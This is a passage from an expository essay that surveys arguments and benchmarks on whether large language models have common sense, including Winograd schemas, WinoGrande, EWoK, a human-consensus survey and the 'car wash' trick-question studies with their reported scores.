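Researchers can address this by controlling the text a model is trained on. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have worked on that text. Yet the models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the subject from the verb, which suggests that they had learned something closer to the grammatical rule. This is good evidence about agreement in English, but it does not show that a chatbot applies rules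 when it answers questions about what melts or what is polite. A single model may well store the names of capital cities, interpolate from similar examples when asked about puddings, and apply a rule to verbs, so researchers have to examine each ability separately.

### What compression requires

Some defenders of scale argue that a model which predicts well enough must have found the structure behind its data. They start from the fact that better predictions allow text to be compressed into fewer bits. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can record that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

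There are a million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each answer is one of 1,999 numbers, so a full list of answers takes about 11 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters can store about a third of the list. If it gets every sum right, it must be using some regularity in addition.

But a model that compresses a list of sums need not be using the addition rule that people learn at school. It can cut the list almost in half by using the fact that 20 + 30 equals 30 + 20. Ordinary file-compression programs also shorten English text considerably by spotting repeated strings. A language model can also leave some of its text badly predicted, and mistakes about rare situations add very little to its average loss. Training therefore puts the least pressure on the model to find structure in the unusual situations that common sense has to handle.

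The structure a model finds is also structure in text, which can differ from structure in the world. A network trained only on medieval astronomy would predict its texts best by learning about epicycles, not gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer don't object to compression itself, since they describe human understanding as building highly compressed causal models. Whether language models compress text in a way that captures causes remains open, and falling loss can't settle this by itself. Gomes and Shyam note that loss falls along a regular curve as models and datasets grow, but that the curve is a much poorer guide to how models will do on tests of reasoning.

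### From the training goal to the ability

People who dismiss all this by saying that a language model only predicts the next token commit the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner cite other philosophers' comparison with natural selection. Selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, and hearts exist because they did this, but hearts can still pump blood. Training likewise favours whatever lowers the loss. To predict how a story about ice cream in a hot car continues, a network could use how often certain phrases occur or some representation of heat and melting, and the training goal does not determine which.

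The opposite inference fails for the same reason. Knowing about heat would help a model predict the story, but it doesn't follow that the model has acquired this knowledge. Zebras don't have wheels, even though wheels would help them escape from lions. Researchers have to examine the trained model to find out what it learned. In the best-known case, they found that a small network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello contained information about the state of the board.

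A model's design does impose some limits before any training. Millière and Buckner mention proofs that the standard type of network cannot solve certain computational problems unless developers change its architecture or the way it produces answers. These arguments are sound because they specify a problem and prove that the system can't solve it, whereas the objection that a model "only predicts tokens" does neither.

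### Words a child hears and words in a corpus

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. A girl who hears 20,000 words a day, to use an illustrative figure, will have heard 73 million by her tenth birthday. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is more than 100,000 times larger. Tenenbaum (2026) points out in *Language Is Not All You Need* that even GPT-2, a small model by later standards, learned from more language than a person meets in a lifetime. Critics suspect that a learner that needs so much text is covering cases one by one, whereas a child gets the point from a few.

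The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the child learns from more than words. She drops cups, gets told off and watches people's faces. She also has a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network usually starts with random weights. Tenenbaum uses the same facts to argue against scaling. Mice have no language, yet they work out how to move around and handle objects in new places. He concludes that brains are built from the start to construct models of the world, and that this is why children learn fast.

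Experiments with less text have narrowed the gap for grammar. Gomes and Shyam cite the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train small models on text closer in amount and kind to a child's experience, and report that these models learn grammar efficiently. They think the question is now about efficiency rather than principle. Grammar may, however, be the easy part. Tenenbaum thinks language models capture the rules of language well but do much worse when a task also needs causal or social reasoning.

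Needing a lot of data to learn something doesn't settle how well the learner ends up understanding it. A pupil who needs 500 exercises to grasp fractions may finally understand them as well as a friend who needed five. A model's need for so much data is a reason to suspect that it relies on having seen similar cases, but only its performance on unfamiliar cases can confirm the suspicion.

### The bitter lesson and whose knowledge it is about

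In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, throughout the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. For example, chess programs that used brute force, searching vast numbers of positions on fast hardware, defeated programs designed around expert ideas about good play. Many people regard language models as the latest example.

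Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that scaling has made models depend on human knowledge more than ever. Researchers no longer write grammar rules into their systems, but the training text is full of human knowledge. Rogers also considers the comparison with chess misleading, because a chess program can generate as many games as it likes and the information in them is equally good throughout. Text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Sutton himself said in September 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

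Rogers thinks models work because a huge sample of text covers common patterns without anyone having to list them. They fail in the long tail of rare patterns, some of which the sample has missed. Nobody knows which ones are missing, so developers can only fix failures as they turn up. She doesn't expect models to fill the gap by generating their own training text, because that text can teach them the format of a summary but cannot supply new facts.

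That last claim seems too strong for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can reject wrong answers and so provide information that no person wrote down. It is much more plausible for manners and morals, because no program can check whether a joke at a funeral was cruel without drawing on what people think about jokes and funerals.

If Rogers is right, "brute force" is a poor name for what language models do, because computation is only half of the explanation. A critic can still object that the understanding belongs to the people who wrote the text. But children also get most of what they know about money, illness and table manners from other people. Sutton has objected that babies and animals do not learn by imitation. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts this but replies that working everything out from scratch would take an enormous amount of computation.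 A learner can understand what it takes from other people or merely recite it, so the origin of a model's knowledge does not show whether the model understands it.

### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum wants to keep language models but give them a smaller job, within a system that reasons in some other way. He contrasts "scaling up", starting with a simple method for learning patterns and hoping that everything else will emerge, with "growing up", starting with a capacity to model the world and adding language later. He blames scaling for the uneven abilities of current systems. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students but less than 75% on one for children in third and fourth grade.

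In one experiment, his group tested how well a system could judge, from a description of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, whether a bump would knock more red or more yellow blocks onto the floor. A language model translated each description into a program that could generate arrangements fitting it, since a phrase like "a tall stack of red blocks" leaves the exact number open. A simple physics simulator then bumped the table in several of these arrangements, and the system averaged the results. Its answers matched people's judgements almost as closely as those of an earlier version that worked from pictures. By contrast, a study published in January 2025 found that models trained on both images and text could name the colours of the blocks but struggled to match people's judgements about whether a stack would stay up.

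Cognitive scientists had written at least part of the code for the simulated world, and Tenenbaum admits that nobody does this for a child. A newer prototype therefore has the language model write a small program for each situation. In one test, people used race results to judge the strength of canoe team members, then learned a new fact, for example that Avery had a stomach virus while racing. The language model generated a suggestion for how the illness might affect the result, the system added this to its program, and the program calculated the probabilities. The system's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning only in words.

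Tenenbaum calls these results preliminary, and they cover only a few kinds of problem. They also support a more favourable view of language models than his title suggests. The language model supplied the connection between a stomach virus and a slow canoe, which is the sort of common sense that critics of scale say it lacks. The explicit program helped to combine such facts consistently. On this evidence, language models may be better at recalling what is relevant to a situation than at working out what follows from it.

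### Several modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that "Do they understand?" is too crude a question. They take seriously the view that it is a category mistake to talk of understanding in a system that only associates tokens with one another. They also ask whether models might form concepts like ours, or whether correlations on an enormous scale might serve the same function. They wonder whether, in that case, it would still make sense to call the correlations spurious or the solutions shortcuts.

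Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins with superhuman ability but perhaps has nothing like a biochemist's grasp of why a protein folds. They expect large statistical models to do best on problems that require a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where there is little data but strong knowledge of causes.

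This proposal may only rename the dispute, since any successful machine, including Block's, could be said to have its own mode of understanding. It is more useful if each mode has its own pattern of mistakes. A system that relied on correlations should be good at judging whether it is rude to arrive late for dinner, because people have written about that so often. It should be much less reliable about a week-old custom, which a person would have to judge by thinking about why lateness bothers the host.

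## Benchmarks of common sense

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which lets researchers compare systems by their scores. The most famous benchmark of common sense tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as a better test of thinking than the Turing test, which a machine can pass by joking and dodging questions. One of their questions is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". Readers see at once that "it" is the trophy, or the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small".

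Levesque and colleagues called such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published a similar one in 1972. Some schemas depend on norms as well as physical facts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) mentions one in which Bob has paid for Charlie's education, but Charlie behaves as if Bob hadn't. "He is very hurt" must be about Bob, and "He is very ungrateful" about Charlie. Readers can tell because they know people owe gratitude for a gift like that.

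### Why statistics were not supposed to help

The two sentences in a schema have the same grammar and almost the same words. A program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, therefore gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a program scores 50% on average, the same as guessing.

Levesque and colleagues also ruled out pairs that word associations could solve. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", since pills are never pregnant. In another sentence, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it was going so fast". Racecars are associated with speed, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. In the remaining pairs, words such as "big" and "small" occur in similar contexts, but swapping them reverses the answer. Levesque and colleagues therefore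 thought that even a huge corpus of English would be of little use, provided nobody had posted the answers on the web, and they called the test "Google-proof".

Their argument works against simple statistics, such as how often two words occur near each other. It is much weaker against a language model, which takes all the preceding text into account. Such a model might learn the pattern that a thing doesn't fit in a container when the thing is too big or the container is too small. Critics and defenders dispute whether learning that pattern would amount to common sense or to a substitute for it. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, later admitted that counting search results had been far too simple a measure of what statistics could do.

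### How models came to solve it

In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without addressing the problem of understanding. For several years no program did well, even by brute force. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs answered 58% of 60 pronoun questions correctly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that no system beat chance on the original collection until 2018, when one scored 57.1%.

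Language models then solved the Winograd Schema Challenge within about a year. Researchers took a model trained to predict text and trained it further on similar pronoun questions. Kocijan and colleagues report that scores rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, while people get about 95%. In 2020 GPT-3 reached nearly 90%. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reports that by 2021 the best models got about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly the human level.

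Some of the schemas were easier than their writers intended. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so an association gives the answer. Annotators found 37 such sentences among the 273 that researchers generally used. That is too few to explain the scores, because a model that got 90.1% overall and all 37 of these right must still have solved about 89% of the others. A critic can agree with Mitchell and Krakauer that large models use subtler associations, but would need evidence from another test.

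Contamination of the training data is another possible explanation. The schemas have been on the web for years, and hundreds of articles quote the trophy sentence, so a model could well have memorised the answer to that one. Memorisation can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a model scores 90% on a two-choice test after seeing half the questions with their answers in training. If it got all of those right, it got 80% of the unfamiliar questions right. It may have known the answers to only 60% of them and guessed the rest, with half of its guesses correct.

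Contamination is a poor explanation for the 2019 breakthrough, however. In June of that year, a model scored 89.0% on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from a previously unreleased collection. The training questions did overlap heavily with the published schemas, which is a reason to distrust high scores on those schemas.

Stricter scoring gives credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. A model that solves 80 pairs out of 100 and picks the same noun twice in each of the other 20 gets 90% of the sentences right but only 80% of the pairs. Kocijan and colleagues cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who changed the scoring, the training and the form of the task to remove such advantages and found that the models' performance dropped significantly. Those models had been specially trained for the task, so the experiments don't show how much a general chatbot's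 performance would drop.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that models had beaten the challenge without anyone solving the problem of common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to do so too. A defender of language models may suspect them of changing the standard after models met it, since in 2012 Levesque and colleagues had called background knowledge "the only explanation that makes sense" of people's ability to answer. But Kocijan and colleagues also had independent evidence. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for their choice, and they gave absurd answers to other everyday questions. This was good evidence against the models of 2022, but it does not apply directly to later models, which would have to be tested again.

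The collection was also narrow. Someone with common sense knows that a large thing won't fit into a smaller container, and can apply this to milk in a bottle, to a picture on a page, or when packing a van. A model could score highly on resolving pronouns without being able to do this. Only one schema required reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs, and none was about an ethical question such as how to share scarce resources.

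### WinoGrande and its filter

In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to fix the Winograd schema test with a much larger collection, WinoGrande. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill instead of a pronoun to interpret, and others checked that the answers were clear to people.

The researchers then filtered out sentences with statistical cues, as *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes. A language model converted each sentence into a vector. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the collection, tried to pick the right answer from the vector alone. The researchers discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right and repeated the process with the rest. In the end, 12,282 sentences remained.

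At first the filter seemed to work, since the best model scored 79.1% while people scored 94%. By 2021 the best models, trained on thousands of WinoGrande examples, scored close to 90%. Quanta Magazine attributes this rise almost entirely to larger networks and more training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports scores for later models. GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples of the task, and Meta's Llama 2 scored 69.2% with 7 billion parameters and 80.2% with 70 billion.

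These results suggest that size helps on such tests, but it may do so by helping a model find cues. The filter removed cues that a simple classifier could detect in one model's vectors, and a larger network might still detect others. The filter also separated some sentences from their twins, so a preference for one noun could again raise a model's score. Kocijan and colleagues found that WinoGrande's sentences often broke the original rules for a good schema.

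GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models of late 2026 may score higher, but it was already within 6.5 points of the human score on WinoGrande. At that level, a difference of two or three points between models may come from badly written test sentences, so the benchmark is no longer much help in settling the dispute.

### Teaching common sense directly

Choi's small network, COMET, which human judges scored above GPT-3, was an attempt to get common sense in another way. Her group trained it on a knowledge graph, a collection of statements linked by labelled relations, in this case of 23 types. For a car repair, for example, the graph includes a next step (paying the bill), a motive (to maintain the car) and a possible obstacle (the car costs too much).

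Choi summed up the lesson as "Language models != knowledge models" ("!=" means "are not"). In her view, a model learns from web text what people write, but it needs explicit statements to learn what they seldom write down.

The comparison was uneven because COMET had been trained on this kind of inference, while GPT-3 had only a few examples. Still, Choi reports that COMET did well on events unlike those in its training data, so it had not just memorised the graph. Her group built COMET from BART, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and Choi counts this transfer as a strength of the method. The result therefore supports adding explicit knowledge to what a model learns from text, but not doing without the text.

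Later models have weakened the stronger reading, that making models larger was the wrong approach. WinoGrande scores kept rising as networks grew. But developers also stopped relying on size alone. Post-training gives a model many examples of good answers, much as the knowledge graph gave COMET examples of good inferences. It is therefore hard to tell whether a recent chatbot's common sense comes from its scale or from being taught with such examples.

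### Pairing sentences with contexts

In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested simpler knowledge with a design that makes some shortcuts useless. Each item has two contexts and two sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. "The piano is right of Ali" is plausible only if he turned left, and "The piano is left of Ali" only if he turned right.

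Write C₁ and C₂ for the contexts and T₁ and T₂ for the sentences that fit them. A model gets half a point for each of these conditions that it meets:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁).

Both conditions compare the same sentence in two contexts, so how common the sentence is doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, a model could rate "The fox chased the rabbit" higher than "The rabbit chased the fox" only because people write it more often. A model that doesn't use the context gets 50%.

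The benchmark has 4,374 items in 11 domains, including social relations, physical interactions, properties of materials, quantities and space. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and collected ratings from 1,262 people. The best model, with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, and people scored 95%. Larger models generally did slightly better.

Spatial relations, such as left and right, were hardest. Models averaged 62% on them, and the best got 75%, compared with 96% for people. Social interactions were easiest, with an average of 86% for models and a best score of 95%. In one of these items, someone is polite or rude to another person, and the model must match this with respecting or insulting them. The models did best where the vocabulary is most normative, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because "rude" and "insult" often appear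 together in print, while the words "left" and "right" alone don't determine where a piano ends up after Ali turns.

Other results also suggest that language models rely on associations. Ivanova and colleagues built a crude baseline that added up word vectors and ignored word order. It scored only 39%, though the models tended to do well on the same items as the baseline, while people showed no such tendency. Replacing names and objects in a template, which should make no difference, moved some models' scores by up to seven points. But the models also scored far above the baseline, so they must have been using more than a sum of word associations.

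The models did worse when Ivanova and colleagues asked them outright to rate or choose, and some gave the same answer to every item. Comparing probabilities revealed knowledge that the direct questions did not, as it also does with grammar. All 20 models were old by the standards of 2026, and none was among the leading commercial systems. The results show what models of that generation learned poorly from text, but a current model may well do much better on left and right.

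To keep the items out of future training data, Ivanova and colleagues put them behind an access form and put the templates in password-protected files. Users must also agree to report any model they train on the items. These steps make accidental contamination less likely, but they depend on users keeping their word.

People made mistakes on EWoK too. If a bakery is north of Chao and he turns around, it is still north of him, but participants often accepted that it was now to the south. Ivanova and colleagues rightly kept their own answer, since the bakery's location doesn't depend on what most people think. Many common-sense questions have no such fact to settle them.

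### Common sense without an answer key

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, dropped the assumption that each question has one right answer. They cite audits of existing benchmarks in which independent annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers. A model may score high on such a benchmark merely because it agrees with the person who wrote it.

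Their study used 4,407 short statements from news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, collections made for AI research and people's own suggestions. The statements range from "A ball is round" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up". In 2022, 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, each rated 50 of the statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

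Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 models and scored models and people alike. A respondent's consensus score, C, is the share of statements on which the respondent's own opinion matches the majority's. The awareness score, A, is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The overall score, which they call commonsensicality, is

M = √(C × A).

Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, had a C of 73.4% and an A of 77.4%, for a combined score of 75.4%. The human median was 79.4%. Nguyen and colleagues also compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that the person had rated. In that comparison, 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median, and the best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people.

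| Model | Parameters | Consensus | Awareness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 billion | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | not public | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | not public | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not public | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |

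Surprisingly, the small open-weight models Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XXL nearly matched GPT-4 and beat GPT-5, both leading commercial models. Within a model family, larger models usually scored higher, with a gain of about 8.6 points for a tenfold increase in size. Llama 2 was an exception, as its smallest version did best. The study suggests that size matters, but that differences in training data and post-training can outweigh a large difference in size.

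Nearly two-thirds of the survey's statements express opinions rather than facts. One says that a particular politician will be an effective leader, and another supports abortion rights. A thoughtful person can reject either and have plenty of common sense, so a low score here is also different from failing to see why a trophy won't fit in a suitcase. Almost all the models scored better when Nguyen and colleagues counted only factual statements or only those about the physical world. Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third of people in the survey, but it got 95.6% on a conventional multiple-choice test of elementary science, compared with 91.7% for people.

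Some majorities were thin as well. Of the 21 people who rated the saying about showing up, 12 agreed with it, so the "right" answer would have flipped if two of them had changed their minds. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. Across the whole set, GPT-5 is also better at predicting ordinary opinion than at agreeing with it, with an awareness score almost eight points above its consensus score, and for many purposes prediction is the more useful ability.

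The method may also have penalised cautious chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues discarded every reply that did not begin with "yes" or "no" and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. If a model begins a refusal with probability 0.90, says "no" with probability 0.06 and "yes" with 0.04, they would record a disagreement with 60% confidence, even though the model would usually decline to answer. This would affect political statements more than statements about balls.

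Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could represent a population. They treated a 90% probability of "yes" as if 90% of an imaginary group had agreed, and calculated how widely each group shared each belief. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 on this measure. The best model correlated with people at 0.43, while GPT-4o, released in 2024, correlated at 0.13, lower than the older GPT-3.5 at 0.33. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training, which rewards a model for settling on one answer. If they are right, training that makes a model better at giving the expected answer can also make it worse at representing how much people disagree. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the models of late 2026 may behave differently.

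## Tests with altered and trick questions

Small changes to benchmark questions can show how a model arrived at its answers, which a score alone does not. A model asked whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers may have learned from text that they weigh the same. Comparing a kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers is no harder, but a model that has only stored the riddle's answer will again say that they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of this riddle.

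Removing a shortcut without changing the task should make a model fail if it relies on that shortcut, but should make no difference if it works out the answer. Researchers can alter a detail that doesn't matter, such as a name, and check that the answer stays the same, or alter the one detail that does matter and check that the answer changes. A trick question adds a familiar cue that points to the wrong answer. The same methods work for moral cases.

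An altered question may be unintentionally harder than the original, and a model that still answers correctly after one change may rely on a shortcut that would fail after another. Researchers also need to know how well people answer the same questions, because a question that confuses everybody is poor evidence about machines.

In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao used this method on the argument test where BERT had come close to human scores. Each item gave a claim and a reason, and the model had to choose which of two statements would make the reason support the claim. One claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. This follows only if other search engines don't redirect to Google. To remove the clues from words such as "not", Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other statement the right one. Every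 word was then equally common in right and wrong answers, and BERT's score fell to chance.

### The car wash question

BERT is tiny by current standards, but much newer models failed a one-line question in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon. The poster told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

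In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to many more systems for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models through a single service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions and the provider's default settings. In a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive".

Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on every model. Only five answered correctly every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 never answered correctly. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. GPT-5 got seven out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got none. Ten runs give only a rough measure of reliability, since a model that is right 90% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all ten right.

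For comparison, a firm called Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". By Wunderlich's published scores, people did better than 46 of the models, though the post says 48. Wunderlich doesn't say who these people were or how Rapidata recruited them, but notes that they had "two buttons and no time to think". If some of them picked a button at random and everyone else chose "drive", 57% must have been guessing. The figure may reflect careless clicking as much as faulty reasoning. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, because the post recommends giving models more context and Opper sells products that help customers do this.

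Some of the right answers came with reasoning no better than that behind the wrong ones. In the single run, two of Perplexity's Sonar models answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs, one of them gave the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk.

Later results on this exact question are mostly anecdotal. In one debate between models published by Opper, GPT-5.2 chose "drive" and Kimi K2.5 chose "walk". In another, GPT-5.4 chose "drive". These were single conversations, and the question was already famous. In a third debate, one model supported "drive" by citing the published test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says that such published examples no longer work because models have learned them. Researchers need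 new questions to find out whether newer models have overcome the problem.

### More questions with hidden obstacles

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 trick questions in 20 categories. In one, the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. In another, the user's internet is down and they must choose whether to google for help or phone the provider. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7%.

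Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest. The eight models averaged 40% on them, but two versions of GPT-4o got none right, and the other six models averaged about 53%. A Chinese translation lowered the overall average only slightly, from 66.6% to 64.0%, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't depend on English wording.

Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test any people. The car wash survey makes that assumption risky. Three of the questions got no correct answers from any model, and without human answers we cannot tell whether the models or the questions were at fault. The results for single categories are also unreliable. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the published totals fit only three, which makes 15 answers per model in each category. Extended thinking raised overall scores by about three points. It lowered GPT-5.4's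 score on everyday physics by 26.7 points, but that drop amounts to four answers.

Wu, Xue and colleagues proposed an explanation they call salience bias in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026). Conspicuous details, especially numbers, draw a model into a calculation before it has checked that the task is possible. They tested this with 1,145 questions about impossible tasks, containing six numbers each on average. In one, workers must move 300 kilograms of sand in loads of at most 8 kilograms, and the user asks how many trips they need and what these will cost. Division gives 38 trips, but the only container is a funnel with an open outlet, so the sand would run out.

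A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not go on to calculate. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight scored below 30%. Models failed more often on questions with more numbers, as the explanation predicts. Many failures occurred even though the model had noticed the problem. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 noticed the obstacle early and still gave the user a plan or a calculation.

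These scores are low partly by design. Wu and colleagues tested questions on strong models, kept those that made the models fail, and made the trap less obvious when a model detected it too easily. They say the collection is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They did not test people, and many people might also answer "38 trips" to a question that looks so much like a school exercise.

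### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or an unclear question

A model that recommends walking probably does have the knowledge that a car wash needs a car. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but the model still needed that knowledge to use it. In Wunderlich's test, the same model mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but then chose "walk".

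Wu and colleagues also took cases in which four models had noticed an obstacle but carried on regardless, and asked about the obstacle alone, without the numbers and the errand. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that salience bias suppresses knowledge that models already have. The experiment supports this only for the retested cases, where the models had already shown some awareness of the problem. Some of the cases in which a model never raised any objection may involve real ignorance.

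Critics of the car wash question blame the failures on its wording, which doesn't say where the car is. Someone whose car is already at the car wash should walk. Jo's experiments make this ambiguity an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials even when the prompt also stated that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The models also typically recommended walking because the distance was short, not because the car might already be there. The newsletter article *The Car Wash Test* adds that, unless told otherwise, listeners normally assume the ordinary case, which here is that the user has a working car with him and wants it washed.

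The remaining explanation is that models have the knowledge but don't apply it. As a remedy, Jo tested a framework that makes the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. With this instruction and a brief description of its role as an adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. The role description alone had no effect. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, whereas in the three failures it had written about getting the person there. The framework made the model state the goal before choosing, without adding any facts about cars, and the rest of the answer followed from the stated goal.

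The remedy worked much less well in a longer prompt. In a follow-up study in March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 20 trials and in another 100. Jo then put the framework inside a working interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The model then answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

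Jo suspects the problem comes from instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal test with the product, the model first recommended walking, worked through the framework, concluded that the car had to be there, and then recommended driving. Both studies used one question and one family of models. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so its perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the prompt.

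Extended reasoning may help for a similar reason. Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, says that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Wunderlich's scores only partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but a reasoning version of Kimi K2 was right only twice.

Common sense includes applying what one knows, so a model that knows a car wash requires a car and still recommends walking there lacks some common sense. But it needs a different fix from a model that doesn't know this, and adding more facts to its training data may not help.

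### Taking the obstacle away

All the questions in Jo's and Wu's studies contained an obstacle, so a model could have improved just by assuming obstacles more often. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem about the car wash question. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be there, or because it recommends driving for any errand. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash can distinguish the two, because walking is then the right answer.

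Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes a hidden constraint and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is far too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged every version, and a pair stayed in the set only if at least four of them agreed on each answer.

Write p_A for how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p_R for how often it chooses the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

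S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, even though it would score perfectly on the usual trick questions. A model that always chooses correctly has a selectivity of 1. The table gives results for four of the ten models tested.

| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
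| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 18% of its answers it followed constraints that had been removed. All ten models made this kind of mistake more often than they overlooked a real constraint. Ordinary trick questions cannot detect this mistake, so they overstate how well the models reason. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, although the human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs stayed in the set.

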